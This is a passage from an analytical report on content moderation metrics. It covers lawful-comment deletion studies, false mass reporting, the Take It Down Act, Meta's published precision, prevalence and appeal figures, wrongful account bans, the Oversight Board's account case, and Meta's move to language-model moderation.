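| Country | Deleted Facebook comments that were lawful | Deleted YouTube comments that were lawful |
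|---|---|---|
| Germany | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Sweden | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| France | 92.1% | 87.5% |

More than half of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion, without abusive or hateful language. The researchers saw the German figures as a sign that NetzDG may have led to too many removals.

The study shows that very few of the comments that disappear are illegal, but not how many were lost to over-enforcement, because a lawful comment may still break the platform's rules. Spam is usually lawful, as are many insults and most nudity. To find over-enforcement, the experts would also have had to judge each comment against Facebook's or YouTube's policies. Comments also disappear when their authors or the people who run the page delete them, and outside observers can't distinguish these deletions from removals by the platform.

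The German result also cannot be attributed to NetzDG without a measurement from before the law. Sweden had no comparable law at the time, and well over 90% of the comments deleted there were lawful too. The platforms' own rules, which are much the same in all three countries, probably explain most of these removals.

The NetzDG reports show how often platforms granted formal legal complaints, while the study covers comments that disappeared for any reason, most of which may never have been reported under the German law. Platforms could therefore reject most legal complaints and still remove a great deal of lawful speech under their own rules.

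### False reports as a weapon

Coordinated false reporting, an example of adversarial Goodhart, works because several reports of the same post are normally better evidence than one. Suppose 1% of reported posts of some kind break the rules, and each independent report triples the odds of a violation. Five reports then raise the probability from 1% to about 71%. But if the five people agreed to report the post, their reports are no better evidence than one report, and the true probability is about 3%.

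In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that coordinated false reports against activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government. Members submitted hundreds of complaints against some targets and thousands against others. Some also created accounts impersonating a target, then reported the real account as the fake one.

The Vietnamese case is better evidence of the tactic than of its effect, because it doesn't show how many of the false reports succeeded. Meta could detect the network only because so many complaints came from connected accounts. A single false copyright notice, like the one against Shokin, cannot be detected this way.

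### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The newest deadline comes from the US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Its duties for platforms took effect a year later. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that these duties cover websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content. A platform has 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and its duplicates, and it faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation if it doesn't comply.

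The law offers much less protection to people whose posts are removed. It provides no counter-notice process, and it shields platforms from liability when they remove lawful images in good faith. A requester must sign the request and state a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. A false request could therefore remove lawful adult material or an embarrassing news photograph. Because the duty to remove extends to identical copies, one mistaken decision can take down many posts, as happened when the Colombian police cartoon was added to Meta's match bank.

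A low threshold for removal is still easier to justify here, as it is for videos that endanger children, because a victim's photograph can spread widely within hours. The law's weakness is that it provides no regular way to find out how often platforms make mistakes.

Enforcement so far has concentrated on platforms that fail to act. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing these duties on May 19, 2026. FTC (2026) announced a website where victims can complain about platforms that ignored a valid request or had no process for making one. *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (FTC, 2026) suggests giving each request a number and sending the victim updates, which would also make missed deadlines easy to trace. According to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*, the agency intends to enforce the duties "vigorously" and has sent companies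 warning letters.

Warnings and complaints about inaction can show whether platforms have set up a process, but not how many lawful images they remove, so they are not yet evidence of over-enforcement.

### What auditors can count

Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar and former Google lawyer, argues in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that deadlines are part of a larger change in which large platforms have begun to treat moderation as a compliance function, as a bank treats the rules on reporting large transactions. In many areas of law, it is sensible for a company to do somewhat more than the rules demand. Too much care with personal data, for example, may cost the company money but may well benefit the public. When a company is too careful about speech, however, it silences people who have done nothing wrong.

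Keller's argument depends on what an auditor can see. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms report their removals to a public database, which by October 2024 held more than nine billion entries. A reader can see how often Discord removed posts as a "risk for public security" but not what any of the posts said. Auditors ask what process produced a platform's rule and which data justify it, because they are not supposed to decide what the right rule would have been. Keller expects platforms to move money and staff towards whatever these audits record.

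Response time is her clearest example. Trust and safety staff told her they expected regulators to concentrate on it because it is easy to measure and sounds neutral. She warns that moderators under time pressure may favour rules they can enforce with one click over rules that need several. This is an example of Holmström and Milgrom's problem, since response time measures the seconds a moderator saves but not the accuracy lost.

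Keller's evidence consists mostly of conversations with people in the industry, and she presents the harm as a risk to watch for. She also accepts that large platforms should answer to the public and that outsiders can't supervise them without standard records.

Supporters of deadlines argue, with good reason, that platforms had often ignored complaints when they had nothing at stake. Before proposing NetzDG, the German justice ministry cited a test by the youth protection organisation jugendschutz.net, which had reported illegal posts through the ordinary user tools. YouTube removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. In the first European monitoring round, platforms reviewed only 40% of reports within a day. A careful decision may also be useless to someone facing threats if it takes three weeks.

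The reply justifies measuring speed, but not speed alone. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation, and Meta has published error figures since 2025, so an audit can in principle count wrong removals too. This narrows Keller's objection. A regulator under political pressure may still prefer the number of hours, which nobody disputes, because an error rate depends on someone's judgement of each post.

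### Copyright and hate speech under the three questions

Copyright owners press the largest services for faster removal, and some of those services now act on most requests within minutes. Whether this has increased wrong removals depends on the type of error. Better software could catch a notice that confuses Usher with *The House of Usher* without leaving any more infringing copies online, so that error is a fault rather than a result of the pressure for speed, though it persists because senders face so little penalty for it. Avoiding the removal of fair uses, by contrast, requires someone to look at the work and consider how the user has used it, which slows removal and exposes the service to liability if it guesses wrong. Services told Urban and colleagues that they remove material to avoid this delay and risk, which is direct evidence that these pressures lead to the removal of permitted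 speech.

Fair use is therefore the better example of a proxy failure, but the size of that failure is unknown. Fair use questions arose in 7.3% of requests to a search engine, which is not a share of removals, and no comparable estimate exists from before services were under pressure to act quickly. Congress also chose part of this outcome when it let services remove material first and hear the user afterwards, as a cheaper alternative to lawsuits, though it could hardly have foreseen five billion requests a year.

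For hate speech, German law and the European code set an even more explicit target of 24 hours. Under the code, the share of reviews completed within a day rose from 40% in 2016 to 90% in 2020. But evidence on the third question is missing. Platforms rejected most German complaints, and the study of deleted comments has no earlier measurement for comparison and didn't assess the comments under the platforms' own rules. Both European figures fell after 2020 while the code remained in force, which is hard to reconcile with companies removing whatever it took to keep their scores up. The French judges' fear was reasonable and may have come true for some posts near the legal line, but these figures don't prove that the deadlines caused over-enforcement.

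## Meta's published error figures since 2025

The European figures on hate speech measure how quickly platforms answered complaints, but not how often their decisions were wrong. In December 2025 Meta began to publish an estimate of how many of its removals are mistakes, having made reducing them a public goal earlier that year. This goal carries the opposite risk from a goal of lower prevalence, because a company can also reduce wrong removals by leaving up more posts that break its rules.

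### From admission to target

After the US election of November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, acknowledged in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024) that the company's error rates were too high and that it too often took down harmless posts. He also promised reporters that Meta would improve its "precision and accuracy", according to Slashdot's *Meta Says It's Mistakenly Moderating Too Much*, which quotes The Verge.

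In January 2025 Meta narrowed its hate speech policy and announced other changes meant to allow more speech. It said it would keep searching for illegal content and severe violations, but would more often wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks.

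Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company then audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. It gave other classifiers additional signals. It also raised the thresholds for automatic removal, which it had lowered in October 2023, and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. Meta said these steps had halved its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it had cut them by more than 75% "on a weekly basis".

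Engadget noted that Meta didn't explain how it had calculated the first reduction. As in the comparison of Arabic and Hebrew enforcement, the number of mistakes depends on the number of removals as well as on precision. A company that halves its removals therefore halves its mistakes even if its decisions are no more accurate. Engadget reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million to 366 million between those two quarters. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* gives a broader count, of removed Facebook posts whose authors were eligible for a notice, which fell about 28%, from over 1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to over 790 million a year later. These counts are not limited to the United States, but they show how much the volume can matter. If American removals also fell by 28%, Meta could have halved its mistakes by reducing the share of wrong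 removals from, say, 15% to 10.4%, which would be a real improvement but a smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

The starting point may also have been unusually bad. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy, an Oxford Internet Institute researcher who previously worked on trust and safety at Canva, examined Meta's figures for adult nudity and sexual activity in late 2024. He found that removals and other actions roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. He concludes that at least some of the additional actions were unjustified.

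That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns the number of mistakes rather than the share of actions that were mistaken. Actions and successful appeals both roughly doubled, so the ratio between them changed much less than either count. Meta may have been about as accurate as before while acting on twice as many posts. In either case, a temporary peak in the last quarter of 2024 would make the following quarters look better, even without the changes Meta announced in January.

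### One removal in ten and one post in a thousand

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta said that about one in ten removals was wrong, but also that there was less than one wrong removal for every 1,000 posts.

Both statements can be true because one gives the mistakes as a share of removals and the other as a share of all posts. Suppose users publish 200 billion posts in a quarter and the platform removes 500 million, 50 million of them wrongly. The mistakes are 10% of removals but 0.025% of posts.

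*Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article by Nightingale for the conservative news site The Post Millennial, reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. These numbers are plausible given Meta's percentages. With precision above 90%, 36.5 million mistakes would mean more than 365 million removals on Facebook, and the same calculation with Instagram's percentage gives more than about 125 million. Together, the two services would have wrongly removed about 570,000 posts a day.

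The share of all posts is the less useful figure for judging over-enforcement, because most posts are so plainly harmless that no system would remove them. Mistakes fall mainly on posts that resemble violations, such as medical pictures, war footage and reclaimed slurs. If all the mistakes in the invented example fell on 1% of posts, those posts would each have a 2.5% risk of mistaken removal instead of 0.025%. Someone who published one such post a day would have about nine wrongly removed each year.

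Meta reported that by the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The share of removals that were wrong fell substantially on Instagram, from as much as 13% to about 8%. The change on Facebook is too small to interpret without exact figures.

An average over several months can also obscure a serious fault. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". The company said its error rate had otherwise stayed the same. If Facebook normally makes about 400,000 wrong removals a day, in line with the reported 36.5 million a quarter, doubling that for three days would add 1.2 million and raise the quarterly total by only about 3%. Daily or weekly figures would have let outsiders see the bug and how long it lasted.

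### How spam affects the total

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company samples removed posts in multiple languages, and the measurement covers most but not yet all of its enforcement actions.

Spam makes up a large part of those actions. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of posts a quarter for spam, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. It would therefore be wrong to apply the precision of spam removals to violence removals. Meta estimates precision for each category, calculates the number of false positives in each, and adds them up:

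false positives = N₁ × (1 − p₁) + N₂ × (1 − p₂) + …,

where N is the number of removals in a category and p is its precision. This is the right way to estimate the total, but readers can't work backwards from the total to the categories.

The following invented figures show how much can change without much effect on overall precision.

| | Spam removals | Spam precision | Violence removals | Violence precision | All wrong removals | Overall precision |
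|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 million | 95% | 8 million | 60% | 18.2 million | 94.1% |
| Violence decisions get much worse | 300 million | 95% | 8 million | 30% | 20.6 million | 93.3% |
| Spam removals halve | 150 million | 95% | 8 million | 60% | 10.7 million | 93.2% |

Overall precision starts at 94%, even though four in ten violence removals are wrong. When violence decisions get much worse, overall precision falls by less than one percentage point. It falls slightly more when the number of spam removals halves, even though neither category has become less accurate. A large spam attack would raise overall precision, provided the software caught the spam accurately.

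Meta's estimate for December 2024 cannot be compared directly with the later figures because it left out large spam attacks. If the later figures include them, the share of enforcement actions that were wrong could have fallen from "one to two out of every 10" to about one in ten without better decisions about any other kind of post.

When Meta has too few samples to estimate precision for a small group of posts, it uses the precision of the next broader group. This is statistically sensible, but it undercounts mistakes in the small group if moderation is less precise there than in the broader group.

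### Whether more violations stayed online

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Cross-Policy Data* gives the number of removals, their precision and the number of false positives. It does not give recall, so none of these three measures depends on how many violations Meta missed.

A team judged only on precision is not penalized for missed violations, so its c_FN is zero. The threshold formula then gives c_FP / (c_FP + 0) = 1, meaning the team would remove only posts that were certain to break the rules. In the earlier worked example, moving from the loose threshold to the strict one raises precision from 31% to 88% but triples missed violations from 1,000 to 3,000.

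When Meta published its first precision figures, Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. It also reported that proactive detection of bullying had fallen by 20% over three quarters, and concluded that people were seeing more harmful posts. The fall in detection is weak evidence of this, because Meta had decided to wait for reports before acting on less severe violations. Its proactive rate would therefore have fallen even if it eventually removed the same posts.

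Prevalence is better evidence because it reflects what people see. Meta repeatedly said that prevalence had stayed consistent for most kinds of violation. The main exception was violent and graphic content, and Facebook's figures look less reassuring side by side.

| Period | Share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
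| April–June 2025 | higher, no figure in the summary | The effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and workflow |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half. Each report compared its figures with those from a recent period, so no single report showed the full increase.

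It is uncertain how much of the increase was real, because Meta changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an earlier increase in the same measure to a similar change, better training. In the second quarter of 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram also rose, but Meta said that actual views of such content had not increased.

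A company can correct for such a change by having reviewers label the same old samples under both procedures. If they find 100 violations under the earlier procedure and 160 under the new one, readers can multiply the older prevalence figures by about 1.6 to compare them with the new ones. Meta's summaries don't include a conversion factor like this.

Meta attributed the increase in violent content in the second quarter of 2025 to its effort to reduce mistakes, which is the clearest evidence that this effort had a downside. It then improved its guidance to limit the increase. The company had also acknowledged that overly narrow enforcement may miss violations. Meta seems to have chosen this trade-off openly, and it was still tracking a measure of the resulting harm. Publishing precision and prevalence together is therefore an improvement on publishing prevalence alone, even if changes in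 labelling make the comparison difficult.

Meta's measurement of prevalence may soon depend less on human judgement. In March 2026 the company said it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In those next figures, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to large language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. If similar models both remove posts and measure prevalence, the measurement may miss the same violations that enforcement missed. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views are of violating posts, and a model fails to recognise the posts behind 30 of those views. If the model removes the other violating posts, human reviewers would still find a prevalence of about 0.03%, but the same model would find none. Meta could check for this by having people label part of each sample without seeing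 the model's answer.

### The leaked hate-speech estimates

Facebook's proactive rate, an earlier metric, made its moderation look far more complete than it was. In October 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had taken from the company. In them, employees estimated that Facebook's automated systems removed posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. The company's public proactive rate for hate speech was above 97% at the time.

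Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 4,000 of them. If its software found 3,880 of those 4,000 before anyone reported them, the proactive rate is 97%. Recall, the share of all hateful posts that Facebook removed, is only 4%. A reader who mistook the proactive rate for recall would overstate how much hate speech Facebook caught by a factor of more than twenty.

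Facebook objected that the leaked estimates left out other steps it took, such as showing posts to fewer people. Rosen argued at the time that prevalence was low and falling, which was also relevant because people may see little hate speech even if a platform removes little of it. Even so, the proactive rate did not measure how much hate speech Facebook caught.

Precision, like the proactive rate, is a percentage of removals, so it doesn't count missed violations. Publishing it without recall could mislead people who worry about those violations, as the proactive rate did.

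### What the Digital Services Act requires

Davy distinguishes operational metrics from evaluation metrics. Operational metrics, such as removals and appeals, count what a platform did. Evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, require a person to judge whether the platform was right. He argues that nearly all the metrics required by the EU's Digital Services Act are operational.

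The exception is Article 15(1)(e), which requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. Davy considers the information published under it so far essentially meaningless. In Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the indicator is the "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that the company later reversed. Meta calls it only a rough guide. In their 2019 report, the outside experts Facebook recruited to assess its metrics warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy.

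For the first half of 2025, the rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta also reports the rate for ordinary Facebook posts in each of 24 languages. All 24 rates were higher than the overall figure, ranging from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. The rate was 10.7% for English, 18.5% for German and 23.1% for Italian.

This is possible because the overall figure includes account closures as well as posts. Facebook's software closed about 105 million accounts in the EU in those six months, mostly for problems with account integrity, but removed only about 19 million ordinary posts. A low reversal rate for accounts would lower the average. The 4.1% figure alone is a poor guide to how often Facebook reverses its removal of Italian posts.

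The figures by language also suggest that a worldwide precision figure may be a poor guide for users in a particular country. If most of the restored Italian posts broke no rule, the precision of automated removals in Italian was probably below 80%, well under the 90% that Meta later reported for Facebook worldwide. The periods and methods differ, so this comparison can't be used to estimate precision in Italian, but it is a reason to ask for precision by language.

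The same report gives appeals by category. The table covers ordinary Facebook posts in the EU, and its last two columns are calculated from Meta's numbers.

| Category | Removed | Appealed | Restored after appeal | Restored ÷ appealed | Restored ÷ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.94 million | 389,000 | 106,000 | 27% | 1.0% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 396,000 | 218,000 | 55% | 7.6% |
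| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 197,000 | 23,000 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 120,000 | 19,000 | 16% | 2.8% |
| Fraud and deception | 593,000 | 141,000 | 76,000 | 54% | 12.8% |
| All categories | 23.80 million | 2.25 million | 786,000 | 35% | 3.3% |

The ratios are approximate because some of the appeals and restorations concern posts removed before January, but they differ greatly between categories. Without spam, which accounts for nearly half of all removals, the share of removed posts that Meta restored after an appeal rises from 3.3% to 5.3%. Nudity removals are a particular concern because Meta's software made about 94% of them and more than half of the appeals succeeded.

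The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. Meta restored only 3.3% of removed posts after an appeal, but the overturn rates for several large languages were between 10% and 23%. Meta may have restored many other posts without an appeal, or the figures by language may leave out many posts, such as spam without recognisable text.

Davy traces the law's choice of metrics to a 2020 questionnaire in which the European Commission asked companies which figures they already published voluntarily. The final requirements closely resemble that list. Changing the metrics would be slow because they are written into the act. For the largest platforms, Davy suggests that regulators could instead press for precision and recall in yearly risk assessments, and that approved researchers could request internal figures under the act's data access rules.

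Davy also writes that Meta has never published its own estimates of precision, which has not been true since December 2025. But his original question, whether Meta became less accurate about nudity in late 2024, remains open because the published figure combines all kinds of removals.

### Better measures

Meta could improve its figures most directly by publishing precision for each category and language, based on random samples of removed posts. This would take considerable but manageable work. To estimate a precision of about 90% to within 2 percentage points for one category in one language, reviewers would have to judge about 860 posts. Meta's European report lists 14 main categories of violation and 24 languages, so covering all 336 combinations would take about 290,000 posts. That is about 1.2% of the ordinary posts Facebook removed in the EU in six months. For combinations with fewer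 than 860 removals, Meta could check every post or publish a wider range.

Measuring missed violations requires a separate sample of posts that stayed up. A random sample would consist almost entirely of harmless posts, so Meta could instead sample more heavily from posts with high classifier scores and then weight the results, as YouTube does when it estimates the violative view rate. Publishing both error rates for each category would make it harder to improve one by worsening the other without anyone noticing.

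Counting removed posts gives equal weight to a removal after one minute and a removal after a week. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) propose measuring *prevented dissemination*, the attention a post would have received if the platform had not removed it. They studied public Facebook posts from news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian, measured how quickly the posts attracted engagement, and built a model to predict how much more each post would get. They estimate that removals prevented only 24% to 30% of the removed posts' predicted engagement, so in most cases Facebook acted after a post had received most of its likely attention.

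The same idea could put the benefits and harms of moderation in the same unit. Suppose a platform's removals prevent 12,000 views of violating posts, while people still see such posts 8,000 times. The platform has prevented 60% of the views those posts would have received. If its wrong removals also prevented 6,000 views of permitted posts, it has blocked one view of a permitted post for every two views of violating posts, a ratio that neither prevalence nor precision measures.

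Prevented views would be a poor measure on their own, though, because they have to be predicted and they give most weight to popular accounts. A breast cancer picture meant for fifty friends would hardly count, however much its removal mattered to the person who posted it, so the number of wrong removals is still needed.

Facebook once objected that ambiguous posts make accuracy difficult to define. Davy answers that the company already used accuracy metrics internally. Meta's current method also allows for disagreement, since the company may have two people judge a sampled post and a third decide if they differ.

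It would be better for Meta to publish those disagreements. Suppose two reviewers check 1,000 removed posts and agree that 850 broke the rules and 60 did not, but disagree about the other 90. Precision is then between 85% and 94%, depending on how the third reviewer decides the disputed posts. Publishing all three numbers would separate plain mistakes from cases in which the rule is unclear, which a company can reduce by rewriting the rule. It would not reveal errors that all of Meta's reviewers share. People from outside the company would have to label some of the same posts to find those errors, including speakers of the dialects in which annotators have misread harmless posts before.

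## Automated account bans and appeals in 2025 and 2026

Meta publishes precision figures for removed posts but not for banned accounts. People who are banned can lose a business or years of photographs. From 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had banned them for things they had not done, including, in some cases, child sexual exploitation. In March 2026, while these complaints continued, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules.

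### Bans that Meta reversed

In June 2025 Instagram banned two British users, David from Aberdeen and Faisal from London, for allegedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. According to Monitor's *Uporabniki Instagrama lažno obtoženi otroške zlorabe*, a Slovenian summary of BBC reporting, both men also lost access to Facebook and Messenger, and Meta sent only generic replies to their appeals. After the BBC took up their cases, Meta quickly restored the accounts and apologised for the mistake.

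The same year, Athenia Rodney lost six Facebook and Instagram accounts over the same accusation. She runs JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. In a New York Times report republished in Spanish by Infobae, Rodney said she had searched the group's photographs for anything that could have triggered the ban and found nothing. Meta's notice said only that its technology had found that her account or activity on it broke the rules. She then remembered that Meta had warned her shortly before the ban about logins from Seattle and Singapore, although she lives in Atlanta.

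In March 2026 Meta told Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband, that her accounts had broken its rules on fraud and deception. The accounts had almost a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not request another review.

The Times asked Meta about five banned accounts, including Rodney's and the Hansons'. Meta investigated and concluded it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for a legitimate reason. Hackers had taken over the other two, including Rodney's. Meta said it had been right to ban them because the hackers had broken its child-safety rules, but it restored both. A Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said the company's older AI moderation tools had banned all five. If so, the cases show that the older tools were still making serious mistakes in 2026, but they are not evidence against the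 newer language models.

The hacked accounts are hard to classify. If the hackers posted abuse material, a reviewer judging only the posts would call the ban correct, although the owner had done nothing wrong. An error rate based on that reviewer's judgement would not count people like Rodney as wrongly banned.

Meta has therefore admitted at least four wrongful bans: the two British cases and two of the five raised by the Times. Users' wider claims are less certain. The petition *Meta Wrongfully Disabling Accounts with No Human Customer Support* alleges that AI has wrongly disabled "countless accounts", often without real human review. The Times reported that more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking for human review of appeals and better explanations of bans. The signatures show that many people are unhappy with the process, but they don't prove that any particular ban was wrong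 or that software decided the appeal.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still make the final decision on appeals against account bans. The published facts don't show whether a person or software rejected the Hansons' appeal. Either human review failed to correct the mistake, or Meta did not follow the practice it describes.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

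The Oversight Board normally reviews decisions about posts, and users can't ask it to reverse a ban. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 4, 2026) came from a pilot in which Meta referred a banned Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that these were credible threats and upheld the ban. It also upheld the removal of three other posts, including one that used an anti-gay slur.

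The ban was therefore not an example of over-enforcement. The Board was more worried that Meta had been too slow, since Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board also used the case to examine how Meta bans accounts in general, and received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission.

Many commenters said Meta had banned them for child exploitation although they had never posted anything related to it. Others said they had received no explanation or could not appeal, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The digital rights group DRF (2026) told the Board that users often don't learn which post led to a penalty, so they can't contest it. DRF submitted its comment in February 2026, which suggests that most comments predate Meta's March announcement and concern its older systems. The Board called the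 reports of failed appeals anecdotal and did not check whether each commenter's ban was justified.

The Board could check Meta's published rules, however, and found them confusing. Meta can permanently ban an account when its strikes, which expire after a year, reach a limit, or after a single "egregious" violation, which the Board calls the "one and done" approach. The Board found it hard to tell which violations fall under which approach. One Meta page also said a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, while another said this may happen after ten.

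The penalties also differed between Facebook and Instagram. Meta can temporarily suspend Facebook accounts, but it told the Board that it doesn't do this on Instagram for policy violations. Short of a permanent ban, it only stops Instagram users from broadcasting live, a feature limited to accounts with more than 1,000 followers. The Board suggested a temporary ban on posting as a step between that restriction and a permanent ban.

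The Board objected to handling appeals by running the same decision through the same automated process again. Meta had rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video in much the same way in 2023. The Board wanted Meta to let users explain in writing why a decision was wrong and to prioritize human review of borderline cases. It thought this was especially important for bans after a single violation.

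The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, although the digital rights group SMEX describes the Board's criticisms as recommendations. Instead, the Board listed good practices for Meta and other platforms. Besides better appeals, these include publishing the number of strikes that leads to a ban, telling users which rule they broke, and disclosing whether automation or a government request played a part. Users should still be able to see this information after a ban. The Board also asked platforms to publish how many accounts they ban under each route, broken down by region and language.

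Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the list. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* said it was unclear whether the company would make substantial changes. Meta had previously said that its European transparency reports include data on account restrictions and the reasons for them, which meets part of the request for figures. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, Board member McConnell credits the company with a new AI support assistant that can explain removals and help users follow an appeal, and says Meta is doing more than most other social media companies to address some of these problems. But the Times reported that in May hackers had exploited Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, and hacked accounts are one source of undeserved bans.

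### What the 13% figure measures

Meta (2026) announced on March 19 that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, language models had already taken over half of the review requests that people used to handle. Meta wanted that share to reach nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. The Financial Times's sources said the main aim was to save money for AI investment, which Meta denied.

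Meta's main evidence for the change is that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says the figures come from tests, run since March, of how well the models enforce content policies. It is unclear from this whether the tests included account bans, which may depend on an account's history and login records as well as on a post. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the published reports don't explain what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered, and that nobody outside Meta has verified the results.

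Meta's summary is consistent with either more or fewer wrong removals, depending on what "mistakes" means. Suppose people review 1,000 posts, of which 200 break the rules. They catch 150 of the violations, miss 50 and wrongly remove 50 permitted posts, so they make 100 mistakes. A model that finds 10% more violations catches 165 and misses 35. If it also makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, it makes 87, of which 52 are wrong removals. The model would satisfy both of Meta's claims while removing two more permitted posts than people did. If "mistakes" means only wrong removals, they would fall from 50 to 43 or 44.

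The 13% figure also depends on which decisions Meta treated as correct. Meta says that before it deploys a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If it used the same method for the 13% figure, the models agreed with those experts more often than ordinary reviewers did. That comparison would be useful, but it would not reveal mistakes that the experts also make. According to heise online, Meta also trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so the models may have learned some of the same mistakes.

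The 13% average may also combine very different results across categories. Meta said that in early tests, AI found twice as many violations involving adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the average includes a category that improved this much, the remaining categories together improved by less than 13%, and some may have become worse. Meta has not published a figure for child exploitation, the category behind many of the complaints.

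A system with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it makes more decisions. If models make 13% fewer mistakes per decision than people did, they will make more mistakes in total once they make about 15% more decisions.

### When a lost account counts as one mistake

An average error rate treats every mistake as equally bad. Removing a comment and banning someone from an account they have used for ten years may each count as one. To take severity into account, a company can multiply the number of mistakes of each kind by a weight for the harm it does:

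total harm = n₁ × s₁ + n₂ × s₂ + …,

where n is the number of mistakes of one kind and s is the weight. In the invented figures below, a model makes 13% fewer mistakes than people but bans more accounts by mistake. A wrongly removed comment has a weight of 1 and a wrongly banned account a weight of 100.

| | Comments wrongly removed | Accounts wrongly banned | Total mistakes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
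| Human reviewers | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,990 |
| Language model | 840 | 30 | 870 | 3,840 |

The model makes fewer mistakes but causes almost twice as much harm. It is the worse choice if losing an account is more than 7.5 times as bad as losing a comment. People will disagree about the right weight, but weighting both mistakes equally is also a judgment, and few people who had lost a business account would accept it.

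The threshold should also depend on the severity of the penalty. In the earlier example, a platform should remove a picture with more than a 1% chance of being child abuse material, but the same evidence may not justify banning the account's owner. If a wrongful ban and accusation are 50 times as bad as wrongly removing a picture, and failing to ban a real offender is 99 times as bad as wrongly removing a picture, the threshold for a ban is 50 / (50 + 99), or about 34%. Between 1% and 34%, the platform could remove the picture and pause the account's uploads until a person has checked, as Discord's system was supposed to do before a bug turned such pauses into bans.

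Requiring several strikes before a ban gives users some protection from isolated errors, which they lose when a single violation leads to a ban. If a platform bans accounts after five strikes and 9% of strikes are wrong (about the share of Facebook removals that Meta estimates are mistakes), all five strikes would be wrong for only about one in 170,000 of the banned accounts, assuming the errors are independent. The protection is much weaker for someone who regularly posts medical pictures or writes in a dialect that the software misclassifies, because the same error will recur.

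A precision figure for all bans could also mislead readers about how often Meta bans real people by mistake. McConnell says Meta disables billions of accounts a year, and in Europe most of Facebook's account closures are for account integrity problems. Suppose a company closes 999 million fake accounts and one million accounts belonging to real people. If 300,000 of those people did nothing wrong, the precision of all its bans is 99.97%, even though 30% of the bans on real people are mistakes. Meta would need to report the two groups separately to show that error rate.

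### Employees' warnings and collected cases

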